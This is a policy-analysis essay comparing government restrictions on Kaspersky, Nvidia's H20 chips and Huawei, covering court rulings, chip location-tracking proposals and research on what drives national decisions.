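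The department gave three grounds: ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence agencies, Russian laws that let those agencies compel help and intercept traffic, and the broad access that antivirus software has to a machine. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that the department said the risk existed whether the Russian government acted "on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky". That wording meant the department did not have to accuse the company of anything. Kaspersky (2018) later said in a court complaint that department officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

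Congress then passed a broader ban in the annual defence act, which the president signed in December. Starting on 1 October 2018, Section 1634 closed both of the directive's gaps by barring the whole federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed, even in part.

### Why the court called the ban prevention

Kaspersky argued that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Kaspersky on 30 November 2018, and Huawei lost a similar case in Texas in 2020. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) explained that a bill of attainder must both single someone out and punish them. The government admitted that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the case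 depended on whether the ban was a punishment.

The court mainly asked whether the burden on Kaspersky was so far out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that the purpose must be a pretence, and found that it was not. Congress wanted to protect federal computers, had heard experts warn about this software, and stopped buying it. Kaspersky suggested less severe options, such as a ban with an expiry date or the normal procedure for excluding a contractor. Tatel replied that the normal procedure only stops future contracts and would have left the software installed.

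The court also compared the ban with historical punishments. Earlier bills of attainder had barred people from their professions or branded them as disloyal, but Kaspersky could still sell to everyone except the federal government, and a company does not suffer from disgrace as a person does. Finally, the court looked for evidence that Congress had meant to punish the company. Kaspersky offered only public remarks by Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the ban's sponsor, which were about protecting government systems.

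None of this required proof that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. The court dismissed the case before any trial of the facts. It used the congressional hearings only to show what Congress had heard, and expressly not as evidence that any of it was true. The ruling does not mention the files on the home computer. Tatel wrote that Congress need not "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". A "not insignificant" probability of a large harm was enough.

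This is roughly an expected-cost argument, although the court did no arithmetic. If *p* is the probability that Russia uses the software against the government, *H* the harm that would result and *C* the cost of replacing it, removal makes sense when

*p* × *H* > *C*

To use invented figures, if the harm would cost $10 billion and replacing the software would cost $10 million, removal pays off whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%. Replacing antivirus software costs far less than replacing base stations, so a government can act against Kaspersky on far weaker evidence than it would need against Huawei.

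But the formula leaves out the replacement's own risks. Another company's antivirus software needs the same access, so what matters is how much more dangerous Kaspersky is than the alternative. The court touched on this comparison, noting that Kaspersky had not identified any other product as open to malicious use as its own. It also said Congress could reasonably treat Kaspersky's Russian ties as different from those of other companies doing business in Russia. A low standard of proof seems right because Congress was choosing a supplier rather than convicting a criminal, but it also means the ruling is not evidence that Kaspersky spied.

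### Germany changes its mind

In October 2017, after the American press reports, the BSI said it had no plans to warn against Kaspersky because it had no evidence of misconduct by the company or of weaknesses in its software. But on 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, it advised everyone in Germany to replace Kaspersky's antivirus products.

The BSI warned that a Russian manufacturer could carry out attacks itself, or that the state could force it to. It said hackers could also spy on the manufacturer without its knowledge, or use it to attack its own customers. The BSI did not ban the software, and it told companies not to switch off their protection before they had a replacement.

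Kaspersky called the decision political and asked the courts for an urgent order against the warning, arguing that its software had no security gap and that nothing indicated Russian state influence over the company. The administrative court in Cologne rejected the request on 1 April. According to Die Presse's *BSI darf vor Antiviren-Hersteller Kaspersky warnen*, the court held that the loss of trust in the manufacturer was itself a security gap, despite the company's transparency measures. Merkur's *Eilantrag abgelehnt Bundesamt durfte vor Virensoftware von Kaspersky warnen* reported that the judges thought Russian developers might misuse the software under pressure or on their own initiative.

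A higher court upheld the decision on 28 April. It found that the BSI had "sufficient indications" of a danger, given the actions of Russian forces and Russian threats against Germany, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*. Kaspersky then complained to the Constitutional Court, which declined in June to hear the case. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) explains that Kaspersky first had to pursue a full case in the lower courts. The Cologne court had done only a summary review, and judges still needed to establish how secure the software was. The German rulings therefore give even less information about the product than the American one does.

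The broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine Der Spiegel investigated how the BSI had decided to issue its warning. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*, an IT security lawyer concluded from their findings that officials had settled on the warning first and then, together with the interior ministry, looked for arguments to support it.

The BSI cited no change in Kaspersky's software. The software already had deep access in 2017, and Russian intelligence could already demand the company's help. But relations between Russia and Germany had changed. Russia had much more reason to attack German networks in March 2022 than a year earlier, so it was more likely to use Kaspersky to do it. The state of relations was therefore part of the evidence for the restriction, though a restriction that follows diplomatic relations may look like a product of rivalry.

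The BSI's position in 2017 is harder to defend. It judged Kaspersky by its conduct then, and treated the lack of misconduct as a reason not to warn anyone. It began judging the company by its origin only after the invasion. If Kaspersky's legal exposure was dangerous in wartime, customers would have benefited from a warning before the war.

### The American ban on sales

In the United States, private customers could still buy the software after 2018. In August 2021, six months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review these sales. Commerce sent Kaspersky a subpoena in May 2022 and a proposed decision in October 2023. Its final determination, in June 2024, was the first ban under the department's rules on technology from foreign adversaries.

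Commerce had to show that the rules covered the sales, which was easy because Kaspersky is under Russian jurisdiction and sold to Americans. It then had to show an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security or to the safety of Americans, but not that harm had already occurred. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) lists some factors officials must weigh, including the kind of vulnerability, whether the threat is persistent, and whether anything short of a ban would reduce it.

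The Bureau based the ban on Russia's power over the company, the software's access to Americans' data, and Kaspersky's control of updates. All three reasons concern what Russia or Kaspersky could do.

On the same day, however, the government made an accusation about conduct when it put two Russian Kaspersky companies and their British parent on the Entity List "for their cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities". A listing requires "specific and articulable facts", but the Bureau disclosed none in its announcement. If those facts are strong, they would be much better evidence than anything in the determination, but the public cannot judge them.

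Kaspersky had to stop making new sales to Americans on 20 July 2024. On 29 September, it also had to stop sending them updates and running its cloud service in the United States. Customers who kept the software faced no penalty, but it would protect them less and less without new malware signatures. The ban did not cover purely informational services, such as training and threat reports.

In September, before the deadline, many American customers found that Kaspersky had removed its antivirus from their computers and installed another company's product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about a move to UltraAV, but some had not expected it to happen without their approval. Kaspersky was presumably trying to keep them protected, but the switch also showed how much a software maker can do to a customer's computer with the access it already has.

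### What Kaspersky offered instead

Kaspersky had been trying to answer these suspicions since October 2017, when it announced a Global Transparency Initiative. It moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and opened centres where governments and business customers can examine its source code, updates and detection rules. Kaspersky (2025) listed European centres in Madrid, Utrecht, Rome and Zurich in a leaflet for German customers. During the American review, the company proposed further safeguards, and it later said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products.

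The determination mentions the transparency initiative only in a footnote, as the source for the statement that Swiss servers hold data from North American users. The detailed reasons for rejecting Kaspersky's proposals are in a confidential appendix. The public text gives the outline:

- Changes to the American staff and offices would leave employees in Russia able to reach the systems.
- Engineers design most of the software outside the United States and could build flaws into the source code. (Britain's experience with Huawei shows how little inspectors can promise about that.)
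- The proposals did not deal with signatures that Kaspersky deliberately withholds, or with misuse of the software's access to the kernel.

The point about withheld signatures is the most convincing, because an outside reviewer cannot examine an update that Kaspersky never wrote. An independent body that distributed the updates could make sure that every customer received the same ones, but it would not know which signatures Kaspersky had withheld from everyone.

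The Bureau held the other proposals to a standard that no security measure meets, objecting that none of the technical measures, alone or combined, was "completely effective". The underlying problem was that Kaspersky offered evidence about its conduct to a department concerned with its jurisdiction. More transparency centres certainly would not have satisfied the Bureau, and it is hard to see what would have, short of separating the American business from the Russian one.

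### Four years without an incident

After the American ban, the BSI confirmed that its own warning still stood, though Germany did not plan to ban sales, according to heise online's *BSI*. In early 2026, that warning was still the only public product warning the agency had ever issued, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*.

By then German law had changed to require the BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of a danger. In *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a set of letters from January 2026, Michels demanded on Kaspersky's behalf that the agency comply. He wrote that no security incident anywhere had borne out the fears of 2022. He also cited an audit of how the company develops and releases its virus databases, a renewed certificate covering the transfer and storage of suspicious files, and Spain's decision to list Kaspersky products as suitable for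 a "high" security level. Spain is a NATO member with access to much the same warnings as Germany, so its different conclusion deserves some weight.

The letters quote internal minutes that Kaspersky obtained under freedom of information law. At a BSI leadership meeting on 8 December 2025, a department head argued for keeping the warning because the facts had not changed and withdrawing it would raise doubts needlessly. The vice-president agreed that the grounds still applied. According to Michels, the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it, and the agency's lawyers had pointed out the risk of a lawsuit. Kaspersky chose these extracts to help its case, but the worry about raising doubts does seem to reflect concern for the agency's reputation.

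Four years without a reported incident are some evidence in Kaspersky's favour, because Russia was at war and hostile to Germany throughout, which was the situation the BSI had warned about. But this is not strong evidence, since a state might save this kind of access for a more serious crisis, and a careful spy would leave no incident to report. Michels also claimed that several organisations were attacked after switching to other suppliers, but he did not show that Kaspersky would have prevented the attacks. A weakness in the BSI's position is that if the war and the company's location are enough to justify the warning, it will last as long as they do, whatever else Kaspersky does.

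*Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that Kaspersky was threatening to sue the BSI in February 2026, and suggests that the recent removal of a Kaspersky executive from an American sanctions list may have encouraged the company. Kaspersky was also trying to change the law to limit the BSI's warnings to flaws that a software patch can fix, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register that was still current in late June 2026 (Lobbyregister, *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI*, 2024). Under that limit, the agency could warn about a mistake in Kaspersky's code, but not about an order from the Russian government.

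## Nvidia in China: suspicion fed by American plans to track chips

Kaspersky's critics had to guess what the Russian government might order the company to do, but Chinese officials who worried about Nvidia could read a bill setting out what American politicians wanted to make it do. Nvidia designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models, including the H20, which it designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to answer questions about backdoors in the H20.

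### A summons based on a bill

The CAC gave its reasons in a short notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reproduces in English. The CAC said serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips. As evidence, it said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location" functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material.

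Neither piece of evidence concerns the H20. The bill had not passed, and the CAC did not name the experts. The CAC may have been referring to a May 2025 Reuters article in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who designed chips when he was a particle physicist, said that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. The CAC was therefore roughly right about what Americans had said on tracking. Foster also wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from booting up, but his plan does not show that Nvidia could already shut chips down.

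The CAC published no technical finding with the notice, and it does not appear to have published one since.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Even if the CAC had later found that Nvidia had failed to fix a security defect, it could have fined the company at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The CAC did not open a formal cybersecurity review of Nvidia, which would have been much more serious. It opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023. Micron failed the review seven weeks later, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products.

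### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips contained no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. It expanded on this that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers would eventually find and use. It likened a GPU that has a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA promoted in 1993 and that had a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access made people trust it less.

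The article responded to the suspicion in Beijing and also argued against the "pundits and policymakers" in America who wanted built-in controls. Nvidia made an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. This exception meant the article did not rule out the tracking tool Nvidia was about to show customers.

Nvidia's denial about the H20 is weak evidence, much like Huawei's, because a company with a hidden switch would deny it too. But Nvidia had a lot to lose if anyone found one, because all its foreign customers would have wondered whether their own chips had one.

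### Beijing warns off the buyers

Meanwhile, over several weeks that summer, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using Nvidia's H20 chips, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices were firmest about government and national security work, including work by private companies.

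In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. Two months later an American export official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Chinese reluctance may not have been the only reason. In January American officials were still arguing with Nvidia about the licence terms, including a duty to identify cloud customers before shipping, according to a Semafor investigation summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo on the H200 and remote-access rules, concluded that Washington had "sent mixed signals" about its aims.

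American chipmakers eventually got approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and a comparable chip from AMD (The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*). But Nvidia stated in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping China licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200 (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*).

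### How a server can tell where a chip is

The tracking that alarmed the CAC is a form of location verification, or checking which country a chip is in after it has been sold. For example, the American government might want to know whether a GPU that Nvidia sold to a data centre in Singapore is still there. GPS won't help, because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular alternative based on signal delay.

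The American government, or someone it trusts, sets up a "landmark" server at a known place in Singapore. The server sends the GPU a message and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Modern Nvidia GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, so the GPU signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. If each message contains a new random number, nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance or have a nearby computer answer in the GPU's place.

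Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond on the clock covers at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 5 ms places the GPU within about 500 km of the server. Shenzhen is some 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms, however good the connection. (Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light through fibre. A cautious inspector might therefore allow 150 km per millisecond, which puts the 5 ms limit at 750 km and still rules out China.)

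The method works because a smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it. For the same reason, a slow reply proves little. If the GPU replies after 40 ms, it could be up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen. But it could also be in Singapore, with the delay caused by a congested network or a roundabout route. A missing reply is also inconclusive, since the owner may have unplugged the machine. The check can quickly clear an honest customer, but in other cases inspectors can only use it to decide where to look.

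The delay also indicates only how far away the chip is, not in which direction, though replies to several servers would narrow down the area. The method also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted it from a GPU in Shenzhen could install it in a computer in Singapore, which would then send fast, correctly signed replies in the GPU's place.

The method would be cheap compared with a smuggling trade worth billions of dollars. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that changing the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million, and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total.

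### Finding a chip is not switching it off

A GPU that responds from the wrong country keeps working. The server operator learns its approximate location but does not see the data it processes. To disable it remotely, Nvidia would have to build in a separate mechanism, either a shutdown command or a requirement for authorization to run.

In 2025, both sides conflated tracking chips with shutting them down remotely. The CAC listed the two together as mature technologies. Nvidia, faced with a bill about tracking, published an article against kill switches, which the bill did not require. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions without due process and left more invasive mechanisms to a later study.

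Foster now wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to have licences and each chip to check its licence before coming online, according to Infobae's report on his interview with MIT Technology Review. This would make a smuggled GPU useless, whereas tracking would only make it visible. But if licences expire or the issuer can revoke them, the plan amounts to a kill switch. An American agency could stop a data centre without sending it any command, by refusing to renew the licences, much as Kaspersky could expose a customer by holding back an update.

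That is close to what the CAC said it feared. So far it is one congressman's plan, although his party takes control of the House in January.

### The Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties, including Foster, introduced a matching bill on 15 May (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). The bills would have required chipmakers to include location verification in advanced chips before exporting them, starting 180 days after enactment. In July, about a week before the CAC's summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

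That July, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and another trade group wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, called this a Catch-22, because the trade groups wanted global-scale tests first but opposed the deployment that would provide them.

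Bill Huizenga, the Republican who led the House bill, tried and failed to add it to the annual defence act in 2025. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* opens with the hope that American technology will become the foundation of AI around the world. The rest of the bill could undermine that hope, since foreign buyers may not want chips that report their location to Washington.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version. Companies would have a year instead of 180 days, and the Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms, including signal checks and regular visits to the data centre. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a reader with no legal background, sensibly objects that "periodic" visits give a smuggler time to move the evidence, and that nuclear inspectors come at short notice for this reason.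 The looser wording also weakens the Chinese objection, because a chip that inspectors count by hand doesn't need to send a signal.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Washington research group, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

### What Nvidia had already built

The trade association told Congress in March 2026 that chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Three months earlier, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) had reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a GPU was in, and had demonstrated it privately to customers. TechInformed explained that the software measured how long a GPU took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. This is the delay method, with those servers as the landmarks.

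Nvidia presented the software as a way for data centres to monitor the temperature, power use and errors of their GPUs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) described it as opt-in and "read-only", so it would report on the GPUs without controlling them. Nvidia released it in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says it also verifies each GPU's identity cryptographically.

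Accounts differ on what Nvidia had told Congress in the meantime. Former congressional staffers told Semafor that in 2025 the company called it impossible to locate chips as the bill required, saying this would take entirely new technology, which smugglers could easily fool. One staffer accused the company of lying. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

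Foster sponsors the bill, so he has a reason to say that it is feasible. Fleet Intelligence partly supports him, but customers choose whether to install it, so it will not catch those with something to hide. Tracking that smugglers cannot avoid is harder to build. Nvidia's engineers may have been thinking of optional software when they told Foster that tracking was possible, and its lobbyists of the harder kind when they told others it was not. The company may also have told each office what suited it. Either way, a Chinese regulator would have been unwise to rely on Nvidia's public statements about what its chips could do.

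### How tracking became compulsory

By the autumn of 2026 the bill had been in Congress for well over a year, and Fleet Intelligence was still optional. A scandal then broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of those chips to China. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him and whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). None of these allegations has been proven, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Singaporean investigators questioned Alice Huang last year but did not find enough evidence to charge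 her. China's foreign ministry called the spying claim "groundless" (Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026)). Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned to his post 11 days later.

Unproven or not, the affair led to three measures within a month.

In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an export rule that requires sellers to get additional licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia and some other countries must identify who is using the chips, and those that serve Chinese AI companies got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The rule targets chip rental as well as smuggling. Chinese technology companies lease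 about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, to use advanced GPUs they are not allowed to import.

On 30 November, the day before Huang faced House investigators, Nvidia announced that some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would show which chips they had and where, so that the Commerce Department could audit them. It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In August 2025 Nvidia had defended location software on the ground that the user controls it, which is no longer true for these customers because they must run the tool.

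The affair also revived the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Senate had already put the act into its version of the defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports, and their sponsors cited the scandal in calling for all three to stay in (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved them on 3 December, the last of the lawmakers who had to, according to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter with sources in the negotiations. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

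That week Huang also reversed a position he had held for more than a year. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted. He now told the Senate that advanced Nvidia chips were reaching China, mostly inside assembled machines and through "the customers of our customers", as ABC Color's *China se opone a politizar la tecnología tras comparecencia de Huang* (2026) reported in Spanish. His admission is better evidence of a smuggling problem than anything yet made public about Megaspeed, because he had strong reason to deny it.

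### How much of China's fear came true

The CAC was largely right about tracking. Nvidia showed customers a working tool within months of the summons, released it within a year, and then made it compulsory for some of them so that the American government could check where the chips were. If an official in Beijing had predicted this in July 2025, most of Nvidia's customers would have found the prediction rather paranoid.

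The claim about the H20 itself has much less support. No one has publicly shown that the chip contains a backdoor or that Nvidia can shut it down remotely. Nvidia's tool is software that a data centre installs on its own machines, where its staff can see it running. The November requirement applies to neoclouds that might pass chips on to China. A Chinese company that bought an H20 legally had little to hide from a location check, because its supplier already knew the chip was in China, though it might still have disliked showing Washington roughly where China's computing power is. The Chinese companies with the most to lose from tracking are those that use American chips in ways Washington has forbidden, or that rent them in places like Johor.

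Like the Americans who banned Kaspersky, the CAC did not wait for proof of misconduct. It had stronger evidence than they did about future orders, since the bill was public. But its evidence about the product was weaker, because it never explained how anyone would reach an H20 from outside. (It could have strengthened its case by citing proven American tampering with other exported equipment, but the notice does not mention any.)

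### Bargaining, and China's own chips

The summons also suited Beijing for reasons unrelated to security. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, pointed out that it came days after trade talks between the two countries in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington reversed its ban on H20 sales. American officials had just said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it would help to hold back Huawei, which makes competing AI chips. If the Chinese government wanted to protect Huawei, or to show that it was not desperate for American chips, it had a good reason to make buyers nervous. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security had already warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones.

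The White House published its AI Action Plan in the same two weeks, so the timing doesn't show whether the regulator acted at the end of July because the plan truly alarmed it or because it wanted leverage in the trade talks.

The notices to buyers were strictest about government and national security work, which suggests a real worry about security. If Beijing had only wanted to help Huawei, it would have had no reason to single out that work, since a private company's order is worth just as much to Huawei. But the CAC never published a finding, and it asked Nvidia to prove that something did not exist, which left the CAC free to decide whether any answer was good enough.

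China's reaction to the American measures of late 2026 points more towards bargaining and trade. By then Washington was moving towards the tracking law that the CAC had cited, and Nvidia had started to impose tracking itself. Yet the foreign ministry complained mainly about losing access to the chips. It called the November export rule "economic coercion" and accused the United States of using spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade" (The New Indian Express' *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026)). When reporters asked about the smuggled chips, it said it was not aware of the details, according to Hindustan Times' *China says 'not aware of specifics'*. On 4 December its spokesman objected to "politicising" technology and exaggerating security concerns, much the same objection that Nvidia's defenders could have made to the CAC's behaviour.

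A state that believed American GPUs were full of backdoors would have less reason to protest losing access to them, though a government can want a product it distrusts, and the foreign ministry and the CAC have different jobs. The most likely explanation is that Chinese officials had a real but limited concern about using these chips for sensitive work, and that Beijing emphasized it much more in public when this helped its position on trade.

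The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggled chips from reaching China, but China's regulators could also cite it as a reason to distrust chips that Nvidia was selling there legally. Transformer reported a related worry that other countries might avoid American chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. In 2025, Huawei's chips were still well behind in quality and the company could make far fewer of them, so most buyers outside China had to choose between a GPU that Washington might one day track and a considerably worse one.

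## What moves governments to act: rivalry, evidence or commercial interest

The H20 summons is consistent with both a regulator's alarm at an American plan and a government's desire for leverage in trade talks. A single case often can't show which motive mattered, because governments have several and announce the respectable ones. Comparisons across many countries and experiments that vary one fact at a time are more likely to separate them.

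Three explanations are worth testing:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry draws attention to real risks | Restrictions follow tension, and the risks prove real when someone looks | Nobody finds a plausible route to harm |
| New evidence drives decisions | Restrictions follow technical findings or intelligence, and countries that know the same things decide alike | Decisions change while the evidence stays the same |
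| Security is a cover for trade protection or bargaining | Bans help domestic firms, and negotiators trade them away | Governments impose bans that hurt their own industry |

### What best predicts a country's position on Huawei

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023), the broadest study, compares the positions of 70 of the world's larger economies as of 15 October 2021. It scores each country, mainly from news reports, on a scale from 1 (using Huawei in 5G without apparent restrictions) to 4 (a full ban). Eighteen countries scored 1, and only six scored 4: Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden.

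They then used ordered logistic regression, a method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no measurable distance between them. It assumes that each country has some underlying hostility to Huawei that nobody can observe directly. In the most successful of their three models, this hostility depends on ties to the United States:

hostility = *b*₁ × alliance + *b*₂ × US troops hosted + *b*₃ × share of arms bought from the US + chance

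Three cut-points divide the hostility scale into the four scores. The regression finds the weights (*b*) and cut-points that make the actual scores most likely. It gives these probabilities, with the other characteristics held at their averages:

| Change in the country's ties to the US | Chance of using Huawei freely | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| From no alliance to an alliance | 41% → 20% | 2% → 6% |
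| From the fewest US troops to the most | 44% → 5% | 2% → 25% |
| From no American arms to the highest share | 31% → 8% | 4% → 18% |

Trade mattered much less. Of six measures of trade with China and the United States, only the share of imports from China had a clear effect, with a larger share making countries somewhat more willing to accept Huawei. Countries with larger economies and military budgets tended to reject the company, but distance from Beijing made no difference.

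Christie and colleagues conclude that countries relying on American protection tend to do what Washington wants. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, did warn that countries using Huawei could lose intelligence sharing and military ties. But countries that host American troops probably also receive more American intelligence, so they may have been persuaded by evidence that others never saw, and the regression cannot separate this from the effect of pressure.

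Another problem is that signing a 5G security agreement with the United States could by itself earn a country a score of 3, so American allies scored higher partly by definition. The study also tested ties to the United States, China's power and trade in separate models, so it is hard to tell how much each matters after accounting for the others.

The study did not measure technical findings, and it left out China's perceived aggressiveness as practically impossible to quantify. Some of the scores suggest that disputes with China can matter. India and Vietnam, which have territorial disputes with China and no defence treaty with Washington, each scored 3. But the Philippines, which has both a dispute with China and a defence treaty with Washington, scored 1. Its president at the time, Rodrigo Duterte, was courting Beijing.

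### Countries with much the same information

None of this isolates the effect of rivalry on a government's decision. A rough alternative is to compare countries that had similar technical information and see whether they made similar decisions.

Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The EU countries all had the same 5G toolbox. *Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe's 5G Infrastructure* (Rühlig and Turcsányi, 2023) gives the share of each European country's 5G radio equipment that came from Chinese vendors, which is a useful check on what governments said they were doing.

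| Country | Shared source of advice | Other circumstances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Five Eyes | Had already kept Huawei out of its national broadband network | Ban in August 2018 |
| New Zealand | Five Eyes | China was its largest export market | Blocked one operator's plan in November 2018, without a general ban |
| Britain | Five Eyes | Had its own inspection centre and a lot of Huawei equipment | Limits in January 2020, ban in July |
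| Canada | Five Eyes | China detained two Canadians from 2018 to 2021 | Ban in May 2022 |
| Latvia | EU toolbox | Depends on NATO for protection against Russia | No Chinese 5G radio equipment |
| Germany | EU toolbox | Large exports to China and a lot of Huawei equipment | 59% Chinese |
| Cyprus | EU toolbox | Outside NATO | 100% Chinese |

Canada's ban came almost four years after Australia's, so shared evidence alone does not explain when the four Five Eyes countries acted. Of the four, Canada had the worst relations with Beijing for much of that period. Its police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request, and China detained the two Canadians days later. The Canadian government announced its ban only after the two were home, by which time the main operators had chosen other 5G suppliers. A dispute with China can therefore delay a ban, at least when China is holding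 a country's citizens hostage.

Latvia had no comparable quarrel with China, and its public was relatively open to Chinese suppliers. Its dependence on the United States and other NATO members against Russia is a more likely reason for its choice, which fits the pattern that Christie and colleagues found. Germany does not fit the pattern well, because it hosts more American troops than any other European country. Christie and colleagues gave Germany a 3, although more than half of its 5G radio equipment was Chinese, so their scores may reflect official positions better than what operators installed. Germany and its operators agreed only in July 2024 to remove Chinese components from the core of the operators' 5G networks.

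The comparison has limits. Allies do not share everything, and a country with thousands of Huawei base stations would pay more to exclude the company than one starting afresh. China's ambassador had also publicly threatened Germany with consequences if it excluded Huawei. But the evidence these governments shared was apparently not enough to determine their decisions.

### Who gained from excluding Huawei

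Tang (2020), in *Huawei Versus the United States?*, asked whether Washington was defending itself against a security threat or had some other goal. Ordinary trade protection explains Washington's actions poorly, because the United States had no large manufacturer of mobile radio equipment to protect. The main beneficiaries were Ericsson in Sweden, Nokia in Finland and Samsung in South Korea. In February 2020 the American attorney general, William Barr, suggested that the United States and its allies buy a controlling stake in Ericsson or Nokia.

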